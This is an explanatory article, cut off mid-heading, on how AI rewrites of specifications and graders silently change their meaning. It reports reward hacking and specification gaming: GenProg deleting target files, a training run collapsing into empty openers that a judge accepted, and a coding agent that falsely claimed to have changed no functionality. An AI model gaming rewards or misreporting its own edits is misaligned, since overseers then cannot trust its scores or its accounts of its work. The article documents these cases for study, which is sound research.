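# Silent changes of meaning when AI rewrites specifications and reward functions

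## What it means for a rewrite to keep the meaning of a specification

A specification is any text or program that defines what counts as correct or wanted behaviour. Examples include an instruction typed to a chatbot, the mathematical contract that accompanies critical software, and the scoring program that marks an AI model's answers during training. AI systems now simplify, translate, restructure and summarise all of these. Each new version is a rewrite, and whoever requests it usually wants the meaning to stay the same.

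A rewrite can read well, run and pass its tests, and still require something different from the original on some inputs. If the difference raises no error and the checks in use do not report it, it is a silent semantic change. To identify such a change, we need to define when two specifications mean the same thing. Computer science has a definition, but whoever applies it must make two choices.

### Three forms of specification, and why AI systems rewrite them

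Plain language is the loosest form of specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader returns 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number. Another returns 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs more than once. Both readings fit the words, so anyone who asks a model to make the request clearer is also asking it to choose between them. People give such texts to models to get better instructions. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to improve one of their own prompts, and the result had clearer instructions and a more structured output format. People also use models to rewrite old software through plain language. *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated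 Software Evolution* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model turns a program into a neutral plain-language description, which experts can correct more easily than code, and then generates the new program from that description. If the description loses a condition, the new program can easily lose it too.

A formal contract states what a program must guarantee in a notation that a machine can check. The precondition specifies which inputs the contract covers, and the postcondition specifies what must be true of the result for those inputs. For a sorting routine, the postcondition might be that the output is in increasing order, and a program called a verifier can then prove that the code meets it on every permitted input. But as *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets this contract, since nothing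 in an empty list is out of order. The contract lacks a clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input.

Models now write contracts like this one from plain-language requirements, and they can reword existing ones. Some rewordings are harmless. For example, merging two postconditions with an "and" changes nothing in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, because the language already combines them that way. But an equally small change can alter the meaning. Amster and colleagues show a contract that is supposed to describe removing the first element of an array, but a single wrong index makes it describe removing the last.

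The third form of specification is executable. A reward function is a program or model that scores behaviour, and training increases that score. A grader is a reward function that checks an answer, for instance by running tests or comparing the answer with a reference. A script that marks arithmetic homework by comparing the last number on the page with the answer key, and returns 1 or 0, is a grader. Most graders are ordinary code, so people want them rewritten for the same reasons as other code. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked models to simplify programs and to make them faster, two common requests. Both apply to graders, and speed matters more than usual because training may call the grader on an enormous number of answers.

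### The same result on every input

Programmers call it refactoring when they restructure code without changing its external behaviour, and the definition of sameness comes from there. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021) credits it to Opdyke: the same input values should produce the same output values before and after. Write f for the original, g for the rewrite, and D for the domain, the set of inputs that the comparison covers. The two are behaviourally equivalent on D if

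f(x) = g(x) for every x in D.

A single x in D with different results is enough to refute equivalence.

The formula fits all three forms if we choose x to suit each one. For a grader, x is an answer and f(x) is its mark. For a contract, x is an input and an output, and f(x) is "accept" or "reject". A plain-language instruction gives us no function to run, so a reader, human or model, has to stand in for f. As the duplicates example shows, two competent readers can interpret the same sentence as different functions.

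The first choice that the definition leaves open is D. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a text for a programming course, has two programs that look for a value in an array and return its position, counting from 0. One searches from the front and the other from the back. Worked through on three inputs, they give:

| Array | Value sought | Search from the front | Search from the back |
|---|---|---|---|
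| 4, 7, 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, 4, 7 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 4, 9 | 7 | 2 | −1 |

The programs are equivalent if D contains only arrays in which the value occurs exactly once, but not if D also includes arrays in which it is repeated or missing. A claim that a rewrite "preserves behaviour" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies D. In practice, the preconditions often determine D. Amster and colleagues count a reworded Dafny contract as meaning-preserving only if the verifier proves it equivalent to the original under the original's preconditions, and Dristi and Dwyer generate test inputs that respect constraints on each program's arguments.

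The second choice is which effects of running the program count as observable results to compare. Comparing only the returned value, the obvious candidate, can easily miss a change in meaning.

A rewrite can change the types of a program's values in a way that an equality test misses. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) describes a list class that converts every string added to it into a special `Word` object. Rope, a conventional refactoring tool, removed the class's own `extend` method, which passed each new string to the method that does the converting. A call to `extend` now reaches Python's built-in version, which adds the plain strings unconverted. The program still runs without error or warning. Because `Word` is itself a kind of string, Python's equality operator would find the old and new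 lists equal, but a test that checked the types of their items would catch the change.

A rewrite can also change a program's meaning by introducing an exception. In a Java example from Gheyi and colleagues, a program reads the first element of an array only if a condition holds. The condition is false and the array is empty, so the program skips the read and prints "ok". A refactoring tool moved the read into the arguments of a new method. Java evaluates arguments before it calls the method, so the rewritten program reads from the empty array and stops with an exception.

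A program can also have side effects, which are changes it makes outside its own result. MIT's text gives the example of a function that sums the absolute values of an array but also overwrites the caller's array with them. Given −5, −3, −2, it returns 10, just as a version that left the array alone would. But if the caller then computes the ordinary sum of the array, the result is 10 instead of −10.

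Researchers do not agree on which behaviours a rewrite must preserve. Gheyi and colleagues count return values, printed output, exceptions and externally visible state. Oliveira and colleagues add timing and synchronisation. This makes sense for programs that run in parallel, but a timing requirement, taken literally, would rule out every rewrite meant to make a program faster. No list is right for all uses, so anyone comparing a rewrite with the original has to state which list they used.

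### Weaker and stronger

When a rewrite is not equivalent to its original, the direction of the change matters. According to Ernst's *Comparing procedure specifications*, a program satisfies a specification if the specification permits every behaviour of the program. Weakening a specification makes it accept behaviour that it used to reject, and strengthening it makes it reject behaviour that it used to accept.

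If a contract requires the lowest position at which a value occurs, a program that searches from the back and returns the first match it finds fails the contract. If a rewrite drops the word "lowest", that program passes. This weakens the contract, and it is easy to do while tidying a sentence.

Making a precondition stricter loosens the contract, whereas making a postcondition stricter tightens it. When the precondition fails, the program is, in the words of an earlier MIT course, "free to do anything", including never finishing. Write P(x) for the precondition and Q(x, y) for the postcondition on input x and output y. The contract accepts the pair (x, y) whenever P(x) is false or Q(x, y) is true. A stricter P is false for more inputs, so the contract accepts more pairs. For example, changing "the value occurs at least once" to "the value occurs exactly once" releases the program from every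 obligation on arrays where the value is repeated, even though the change reads like added precision.

A rewrite can also make a specification accept some behaviour it used to reject and reject some it used to accept. This happens if the new version drops "lowest" but adds that the program must return −1 when the value is missing. MIT calls two such specifications incomparable.

Neither strengthening nor weakening a specification is safe in general. For callers who rely on a program's guarantees, a stronger contract can safely replace the original, but a weaker one cannot. In a grader that marks many different answers, strengthening also does harm, because answers that rightly passed before can now fail. Some reward functions give graded scores rather than a pass or fail, so deciding whether two of them are equivalent requires a different test.

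### The text, the intention and the original

Suppose two models rewrite the earlier sorting contract, which an empty output list satisfies. The first model shortens the contract without changing its content. The second adds the missing requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. Which rewrite kept the meaning?

The first rewrite kept the meaning, if the standard is the original text. The second matches what the author intended and is the better contract, but it changes the meaning because it rejects the empty-list program that the original accepted. The argument gets muddled when people conflate three questions: whether the rewrite matches the original text, whether it matches what the author meant, and whether the original was right.

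Fidelity to the text and fidelity to intent need different evidence. Checking a rewrite against the original text means comparing two documents, and for formal contracts and programs a machine can sometimes do this without knowing anything about the author. Checking it against intent requires evidence of what a person wanted. Lahiri argues that the user is a specification's only oracle, the term in testing for whatever decides whether a result is right. Even a plain-language requirement is only another text, so a contract that agrees perfectly with it may still miss what its author wanted. The original may also be wrong. Ernst warns against assuming that a specification is right, because when it disagrees with a program, either or both may be wrong.

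Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants) from the design specification (what the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). A rewrite replaces the design specification, and comparing the old and new texts will not show whether the new one is closer to the ideal or further from it. The same problem arises in *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), where models revise plain-language descriptions of existing programs. Reviewers who find that a description omits part of a program's interface need to know the scope of the modernisation before they can call the omission a defect.

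When a model finds an apparent mistake, one policy is to reproduce the original, faults included, and propose each correction as a separate change. *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (2016) makes this policy precise by distinguishing two kinds of preservation. Under strict preservation, the old and new programs have the same set of possible behaviours. Under relaxed preservation, they differ, but the developer states exactly how. In the paper's example, the original could print either AB or BA, and the new version can print only AB. *VClare* (2026), a system for generating hardware designs, treats faulty specifications in a similar way. A model lists up to three suspected inconsistencies, and for each one that passes validation, it edits only the incorrect statement.

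The other policy, letting the model repair the specification as it goes, has real advantages. Authors make mistakes, and a reviser who faithfully copies the broken sorting contract has delivered something useless. Every query also uses up attention the author hoped to save, and the model will often guess right. But Lahiri observes that a model resolves an ambiguity by matching patterns in its training data, with no grounding in what this particular user wants. When it guesses wrong, a reviewer who later finds a difference cannot tell the error from a deliberate repair. Even a correct repair can upset someone who relied on the old behaviour.

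Repairing a specification while rewriting it probably carries little risk when its author will read the draft line by line. Preserving the original meaning first looks like the better default for a contract that other programs depend on, or for a grader that will mark thousands of answers unsupervised. Someone can then check whether the rewrite is faithful to the text, and the author can decide whether the text says what was intended.

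### What makes a change silent

Many bad rewrites are easy to notice. Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 faults that Java refactoring tools had introduced over more than a decade. In 185 of them, the new program did not compile, so the developer would notice immediately. The other 41 compiled but behaved differently from the original. Before looking for differences in meaning, Dristi and Dwyer likewise excluded AI rewrites that failed to compile or ran out of time.

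A failed test is nearly as noticeable as a crash, but a test checks only the inputs it contains. Some of the rewrites that Dristi and Dwyer examined passed every test in the existing suite but gave different outputs on other inputs. In a survey covering many tasks, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) also conclude that passing tests does not by itself establish behavioural equivalence. Proof has a similar limit, because the verifier compares the code with the contract and not with the requirement. In the Dafny set of Amster and colleagues, every deliberately mismatched pair of requirement and contract still passes verification.

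So whether a change is silent depends as much on the checks in use as on the change itself. The Java program that reads from an empty array throws an exception the first time someone runs it on one, but the error goes unnoticed until then.

### Reward and training

Reinforcement learning trains a model using a reward function. The model attempts a task, such as solving a problem, and the reward function gives the attempt a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the cycle repeats.

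The designer's intention affects training only through the reward. Training has no step for checking what the designer meant, as a colleague could by asking what an odd instruction was for. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), writing for the AI company DeepMind, use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner give the example of a boat in a racing game, where the points were supposed to stand for racing well. The trained system earned the most points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished the race.

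That reward was a poor stand-in from the start, without any rewrite. But a rewrite that changes a good reward on a few inputs can create the same kind of gap. D is also harder to choose for a reward function than for other programs, because the inputs are the model's own attempts, which shift during training. An input that was too rare to matter at the beginning can become common if the rewritten function gives it a high reward.

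## Why empty inputs and other edge cases separate near-identical rules

Take a reward function for a model that is learning to program. It runs a set of tests on each program the model submits and returns the share that pass:

f = passed / total if total is above 0, and f = 0 otherwise.

An engineer asks an AI assistant for a one-line version without the special case and gets this:

g = 1 − failed / max(total, 1).

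At first sight g is the same rule. The share of tests that pass is one minus the share that fail, and max(total, 1), the larger of total and 1, prevents a division by zero. But this pass-rate pair agrees on only two of these four results:

| Test results | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 4 passed | 1 | 1 |
| 3 passed, 1 failed | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 passed, 1 skipped | 0.75 | 1 |
| No tests | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are the ones most people would try before accepting the new version.

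The third row exposes the assumption that every test either passes or fails. Test frameworks usually allow a third outcome: a test can skip itself, for instance because it needs a database that the machine doesn't have. If total includes skipped tests, then passed + failed + skipped = total, and whenever total is above 0,

g − f = skipped / total.

The gap is exactly the share of skipped tests. If all of them skip, f gives 0 and g gives full marks.

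The fourth row exposes the assumption that there is at least one test. With no tests, there are no failures, so g = 1 − 0/1 = 1. The special case in f prevented a division by zero, but it also enforced a decision that a program with no test results earns nothing. The new guard prevents the division by zero but drops that decision. This case can arise if a submitted program stops the test files from loading and the framework then reports zero tests. Training on g would reinforce that behavior.

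The guard max(total, 1) does not change the meaning. The formula passed / max(total, 1) is as short as g and matches f on every possible set of counts, because no tests also means no passes, and 0/1 is 0. The meaning changes when the formula subtracts failures from full marks instead of counting passes, because anything that produces neither a pass nor a failure then counts in the program's favour.

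That isn't always wrong. If a test is skipped because it applies only to Windows, f penalizes a programmer on Linux for something they could not have done, and an author might well prefer g's treatment. But g is still a different rule, and the engineer asked only for a shorter version of f.

### What operations return when there is nothing to work on

The empty case causes trouble beyond test counts because every operation that combines a list into one result needs some answer for an empty list. For several common operations, the answer follows from mathematics. If we split a list in two and add the sums of the parts, we should get the sum of the whole list. When one part is empty, this works only if its sum is 0. By the same argument, the product of an empty list is 1, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. "All" must give true, because "true and x" is x, and "any" must give false. A maximum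 has no such neutral value among the ordinary numbers, so Python stops with an error, and a mean would be zero divided by zero.

These conventions are sensible, but they don't match each other, so swapping one operation for a similar one can flip the result on an empty list:

| Operation | Result on an empty list | Innocent-looking edit | What changes on an empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | True | Shorten "there is a test and every test passes" to "all tests pass" | Reject becomes accept |
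| Any | False | Change "some source supports the claim" to "no source contradicts the claim" | Reject becomes accept |
| Sum | 0 | Replace "add the points earned" with "start from full marks and subtract the points lost" | 0 becomes full marks |
| Product | 1 | Replace the minimum of the step scores, each 0 or 1, with their product | An error becomes 1 |
| Maximum | Error | Replace the built-in function with a loop that starts from 0 | An error becomes 0 |
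| Mean | Undefined | To average a set of errors, divide their sum by max(count, 1) | Undefined becomes an average error of 0 |

The change in the product row is the hardest to spot. When every step scores 0 or 1, the minimum and the product agree on every list with at least one step. They differ only on an answer with no steps, which used to crash the grader and now gets the top score.

The last two edits replace a crash with a plausible number, which looks like an improvement but hides the fact that there was nothing to measure. This does the most damage when the number measures error, because 0 is then a perfect result. The loop that starts from 0 also returns the wrong maximum when every score is negative. If the scores are −3 and −1, it returns 0 instead of −1.

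Some of these conventions also differ between programming languages, so a translation that looks faithful can change the result. Python gives 0 for the sum of an empty list, but SQL, the standard database query language, gives a missing value for the sum of no rows. The maximum of no numbers is minus infinity in JavaScript but raises an error in Python.

### Missing values, not-a-number, integer division and ties

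A missing value and an empty list often mean opposite things. Suppose a setting lists the folders in which an AI agent may write files. If the setting is missing, the agent may write anywhere, and if the list is empty, it may write nowhere. A Python program could express this as `allowed is None or folder in allowed`, where `None` marks a missing value. A natural simplification is `not allowed or folder in allowed`. But Python treats both `None` and an empty list as false, so the shorter rule also lets the agent write anywhere when the list is empty. Python treats zero as false too, so if a program replaces missing scores with 0.5, shortening the test to `score or 0.5` also replaces every real score of 0.

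Missing values can also be in the data. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a case from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems repair real software. The task was to make a curve-fitting function in the Python package seaborn handle missing values of x and y. One AI-written patch removes the missing values from x and from y separately, and stops with an error if the two lists then differ in length. The benchmark accepted it, because its test has x and y missing only in the same rows. Consider four rows instead:

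| Row | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | missing |
| 3 | missing | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |

Removing values separately leaves [1, 2, 4] and [5, 7, 8]. The lengths match, so there is no error, but the function fits a curve through the point (2, 7), which was never in the data. A correct version keeps only rows 1 and 4.

NaN, or not-a-number, is a value that stands for an undefined numerical result. NumPy, a widely used Python library, returns it for the mean of an empty list, with only a warning. Every "less than", "greater than" or "equal to" comparison with NaN is false. So "accept if the score is at least 0.5, otherwise reject" rejects NaN, while "reject if the score is below 0.5, otherwise accept" accepts it. The two rules agree on every ordinary number, and programmers often reverse conditions like this to make code easier to read. Changing the order of inputs can also change the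 result, since Python's max function returns whichever of NaN and 1 comes first.

Integer division is mostly a danger when translating code between languages. In Python, 3 / 4 is 0.75, but in Java, dividing the same two integers gives 0 because Java discards the remainder. If f were copied symbol for symbol into Java with integer counts, it would give 1 when every test passes and 0 otherwise. Checking it on one program that passes every test and one that fails them all would reveal no difference. Even within Java, `100 * passed / total` gives 75 for three passes out of four, but `passed / total * 100` gives 0.

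Ties look like the mildest edge case. Changing "more than half of the judges" to "at least half" matters only when the judges split evenly. Zhu and colleagues give a less obvious example from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into SQL. The question asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. One query finds the smallest population and returns every country with that population. The other sorts the countries by population and returns the first. If two countries tie for smallest, the first query returns both and the second returns only one. Zhu and colleagues regard both queries as correct answers to an ambiguous question, but BIRD compares each query's output with that of a single reference query, so it can reject a correct answer.

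The same two queries can also return different results when values are missing. In SQLite, a common database program, missing values sort before all numbers, so the second query can return a country with no recorded population. The first query ignores such countries when it looks for the minimum.

Random testing may miss differences between rules that appear only on edge cases. KernelBench, for example, tests AI-written programs for graphics processors on random inputs, and Zhu and colleagues note that its input generator does not cover edge cases such as empty inputs.

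### "All reviewers" when there are no reviewers

Plain-language instructions have the same problem. Suppose a company lets an AI agent merge code changes into its main product. The rule is "merge a change only after the reviewers approve", and a model rewrites it as "merge a change only if all reviewers have approved". The two sentences have the same effect whether there is one reviewer or five. But if nobody has assigned a reviewer, an agent following the first sentence waits for an approval that never comes. A strictly logical reader of the second sentence would consider the condition already met, and a program that applies Python's `all` to the empty list of reviewers would get `True`. If the agent has no other condition to meet, it will probably merge the change unreviewed.

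A human reader might stop and ask who the reviewers are. The underlying question is whether "all X are Y" implies that some X exists, which philosophers call existential import. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997), most English speakers tend to think it does. Aristotle's logic also allows the step from "all X are Y" to "some X are Y", so "all X are Y" has to be false when there are no Xs.

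Modern logic takes the other view. It reads "every S is P" as "for any x, if x is S, then x is P", in symbols

∀x (Sx → Px).

A statement of this kind is false only if some S is not P. When there are no Ss, there can be no such exception, so the statement is true. Logicians call this a vacuous truth. It has odd results: in the example of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition*, "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" are both true. Anyone who wants the everyday meaning can add a clause requiring that at least one S exists:

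∀x (Sx → Px) & ∃x Sx.

The special case in f does the job of that second clause.

Medieval logicians had a rule that fits the pass-rate pair even better. By the end of the fourteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they commonly held that affirmative statements have existential import and negative ones do not. On that view, when there are no tests, "every test passed" is false and "no test failed" is true. The step from "every S is P" to "no S is non-P" is now called obversion. John Buridan pointed out in the fourteenth century that when there may be no Ss, this step is valid but the reverse is not, so the negative statement is weaker.

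Full marks under f require at least one test and a pass on every test, while full marks under g require only that no test failed. Replacing f with g therefore means taking Buridan's step and wrongly treating the result as equivalent. It also means treating "failed" as if it meant "did not pass", a second mistake that obversion doesn't involve and that lets the skipped tests through.

Not every "all" needs an "at least one" beside it. There are good reasons for the modern reading, which allows vacuous truth. People often want to state a general rule without knowing whether anything falls under it, and sometimes they hope that nothing will. Pima Open's *Module 3*, a textbook chapter on Aristotelian logic, has the example of a rule about deserters whose purpose is to ensure that there are none. Software has similar rules. "Release the product once all reported security faults have been fixed"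 should allow a release when there are no reported faults. If a model added "and there is at least one" to that sentence as a precaution, a product with no reported faults could not be released.

The release rule and the merge rule have the same logical form, but an empty list should allow a release and block a merge. The merge rule exists to make sure that somebody has looked at the change, and an empty list means that nobody has, whereas the release rule exists to remove obstacles, and an empty list means there are none. Anyone who rewrites either rule therefore has to know its purpose, which the rule doesn't state.

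A third option comes from the philosopher Peter Strawson, who suggested in 1952 that a statement about an empty class is neither true nor false. For the merge rule, this would mean stopping to report that the change has no reviewers, which seems better than merging it or waiting forever.

Timothy Smiley found a weakness in Strawson's proposal in 1967. Strawson counted an inference as valid if it never leads directly from a true statement to a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the weakness with a chain that starts from a truth, "no man is a chimera" (a chimera is a mythical monster), and takes only steps that are valid by this standard:

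1. No man is a chimera. (True)
2. No chimera is a man. (Neither, since there are no chimeras)
3. Every chimera is a non-man. (Neither)
4. Some chimera is a non-man. (Neither)
5. Some non-man is a chimera. (False)

The whole chain goes from true to false even though no single step does. Programs can fail in a similar way. The average score of an empty list comes out as NaN, which is neither a pass nor a fail, but a later line that rejects only scores below 0.5 accepts it. A third value protects a specification only if every later step handles it properly.

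### Graders that rewarded empty answers

The oldest documented case here of a grader rewarding an empty output comes from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by a process modelled on evolution. It generates many variants of a program, and the more tests a variant passes, the more offspring it is likely to have. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that measured whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passes such a test and also meets the sorting contract of Amster and colleagues. People had written this inadequate test, and no AI system had rewritten it. Lehman and colleagues remark that people who write such tests have human programmers in mind, and a human would be unlikely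 to submit a sorting program that returns nothing.

In another GenProg experiment, the missing value was the correct answer. The score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in a text file, and one variant deleted the target files when it ran. With nothing to compare against, the scoring function gave perfect marks to that variant and all the others, although they were still broken. Again, the flaw was in the original scoring function. The collection consists of anecdotes, many first-hand, so it is good evidence that such things happen but not of how often. In the GenProg cases, the researchers solved the problem by correcting the scoring function or forbidding certain behaviour.

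Modern benchmarks for AI agents have had similar problems. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow a written policy. It is graded by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. Some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. The designers' own grading rule caused this, without any rewrite by a model.

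For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite 35% on the airline tasks for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested other models on 50 airline tasks, and five of its ten listed results are also below the do-nothing agent's 38%, including 30% for GPT-5 and 20% for o3. The best is 56%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from separate papers, and GPT-5's lower score doesn't mean it understood airline policy less well than a program that does nothing. An agent that tries to help can do the wrong thing on tasks that an idle agent passes because inaction is correct. But someone who reads 30% as "solves 30% of the problems" will misjudge the model, and Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a do-nothing agent's score alongside the others.

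The τ-bench rule correctly requires a refused request to leave the database unchanged, but it doesn't require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer no. Its successor, τ²-bench, has the same problem. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), many of its tasks also call for a refusal, and these are the tasks on which grading by outcome and grading by behaviour give different results. In *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes graders for agent tasks, a grader for τ²-bench receives the agent's messages as well as the database before and after the task, so it could check whether the agent refused the request or simply stayed silent.

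A grader can also be a language model, which has no explicit formula for the empty case. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses such a judge for some answers, and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A". An empty reply and a considered "not applicable" are at least similar. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a far stranger failure. They gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response to mark, and made the response a single blank space. Every acceptance is a false positive, a wrong answer that the grader accepts. These are the false-positive rates for some of the twelve judges on three sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME):

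| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.0% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| General-Verifier | 53.4% | 66.8% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 29.0% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 17.2% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.8% | 57.7% | 56.2% |

General-Verifier was trained specifically to mark answers, so specialised training did not guarantee protection. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The fault was in the judges rather than in rewritten instructions, since the general-purpose models all received the same standard prompt and the specialised ones received their own default prompts.

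Zhao and colleagues found the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which its judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept accepting.

One possible explanation is that the judge works out the answer itself, sees that it matches the reference and overlooks the missing response. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this. When they removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5 72B over ten such empty or near-empty responses fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K. On a set of more general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the full explanation.

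A line of code could reject blank responses before they reach the judge, but it would not stop the word "Solution", which GPT-4o accepted as correct for 40.1% of the GSM8K problems. Zhao and colleagues instead trained new judges on 20,000 additional examples of worthless responses, each only the first sentence of a model's solution. The smaller of the two new judges accepted none of the ten responses on any of the three mathematics sets, and accepted each on at most 2.9% of the general reasoning questions.

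## How often AI rewrites change what a program does

The graders in the previous section were faulty from the start. Programs are the best place to measure how often a rewrite introduces such faults, because researchers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Reported failure rates range from about 5% to more than two thirds, depending largely on how much code the model replaces, what the user asks for and how thoroughly researchers check for differences.

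### Short Python programs

Dristi and Dwyer took 364 problems with working solutions from three standard collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain single functions, and APPS contains complete programs. Six models rewrote each solution twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, which gave 4,368 rewrites. Both prompts included an instruction to return the code unchanged if the model could not rewrite it safely.

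After discarding rewrites that failed to compile or ran out of time, they had 3,538 left to analyse. They used differential testing, running each rewrite and its original on the same generated inputs. A function got 2,000 inputs and a complete program got 1,000, and a single different output was enough to count the rewrite as non-equivalent. These are the shares of non-equivalent rewrites:

| Model | All rewrites | APPS, made simpler | APPS, made faster |
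|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 20% | 29% |
| Olmo-3 | 22% | 44% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22% | 30% | 28% |
| CodeLlama | 26% | 27% | 16% |
| StarChat2 | 34% | 46% | 35% |
| Codestral | 35% | 40% | 42% |

Across all models and collections, about 26% of rewrites were non-equivalent whether the models were simplifying or optimising, although simplifying usually needs smaller edits. But GPT-4o produced non-equivalent rewrites less often when simplifying than when optimising on all three collections (9% against 20% on HumanEval), while Olmo-3 and CodeLlama produced them more often on all three.

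Of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites, the tests that come with the problems caught 731 and missed 202, or 21.65%. Those 202 are silent semantic changes for anyone relying on the tests, and they make up 5.7% of all the rewrites analysed. Having more tests didn't help, since the tests missed about 22% of the changes both in APPS, which has about 21 tests per problem, and in MBPP, which has three. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that the extra APPS tests mostly exercise the same paths through the program.

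The overall rate could be too low, because even 2,000 inputs may miss a rare one where the two versions differ. It could also overstate the practical harm, because a rewrite that is wrong on one strange input counts the same as one that is wrong on every input.

A bigger limitation is the age of the models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and CodeLlama from 2023, and only Olmo-3 was new when the study appeared in February 2026. The finding about tests may hold up better than the rates. Stronger models probably make fewer of the blatant mistakes that a few tests catch, so the mistakes that remain could be harder to detect.

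### Newer models on short programs

Some studies report better results on short programs. Even with GPT-4o, about eight in ten rewritten Python classes in *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026) passed all their tests in every one of ten runs. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5's rewrites passed on the first attempt 91% of the time. Both results rely on existing tests, which would have missed about a fifth of the changes that Dristi and Dwyer found.

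In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to clean up 1,000 competition programs of 60 to 120 lines and make them easier to maintain. About 15% of the rewrites failed a test when the model produced the whole new program in one reply, but only about 5% did when it worked as a coding agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

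Borg and colleagues had disabled the agent's tool for running code, so it didn't get the better result by testing its own work. It may have done better because an agent editing an existing file leaves more of it unchanged, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The agent sometimes claimed to have changed no functionality when it had.

Repeated rewriting doesn't seem disastrous either. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote the same code to make it more readable, and the average test pass rate fell only very slightly with each round. Some of the failures were trivial, such as when the model reworded an error message and a test checked for the old wording. Whether that counts as a change in behaviour depends on who reads the message. A person wouldn't care, but a grader that searches a log for the exact phrase would give a different mark.

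The most recent results are less encouraging. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierRefactor*, asked six current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to make existing code run faster without changing its behaviour. Half of the 60 tasks kept the original language, and the other half required a translation into Rust or Go. Each model tried each task three times, for 1,080 runs in all. A run passed the behaviour test only if it matched the original on every hidden check:

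| Size of the code | Median length in lines | Passed, same language | Passed, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 48 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Module | 186 | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Package | 1,420 | 86.5% | 32.6% |
| Repository | 14,280 | 95.4% | 74.1% |

The kernels are routines of 18 to 96 lines, about the size of many reward functions. One in five same-language rewrites of them failed. GPT-6 Astra passed 40 of its 54 kernel runs (translations included) but all 27 of its runs on whole repositories.

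Among the same-language tasks, the shortest code did worst, most likely because an agent can speed up a large repository by editing a small part of it but has to redesign most of a 48-line routine. If so, the share of the code that a rewrite replaces matters more than the code's total length. The number of checks also differed, with a median of 57 for a kernel and 13 for a repository, although one repository check could contain thousands of assertions.

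The failure rate may be higher on kernels (20%) than for the Claude Code agent (5%) because making a program faster often requires a new algorithm, while making it easier to read rarely does. In Dristi and Dwyer's study, GPT-4o also failed about 20% of the time when asked to speed up HumanEval functions. The programs and checks were different, so the similar rates aren't evidence that models haven't improved since 2024, but they do suggest that asking for speed remains risky even with the strongest models.

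Not all of these failures would be silent, since a rewrite that crashes also counts as a failure. But some of the failed rewrites were nearly correct. In one package-scale task, an agent rewrote Python code for handling network addresses. The new version was faster and passed 1,564 of 1,567 assertions, but broke some obscure rules about subnet masks, the numbers that mark off part of a network.

### Migrating whole repositories

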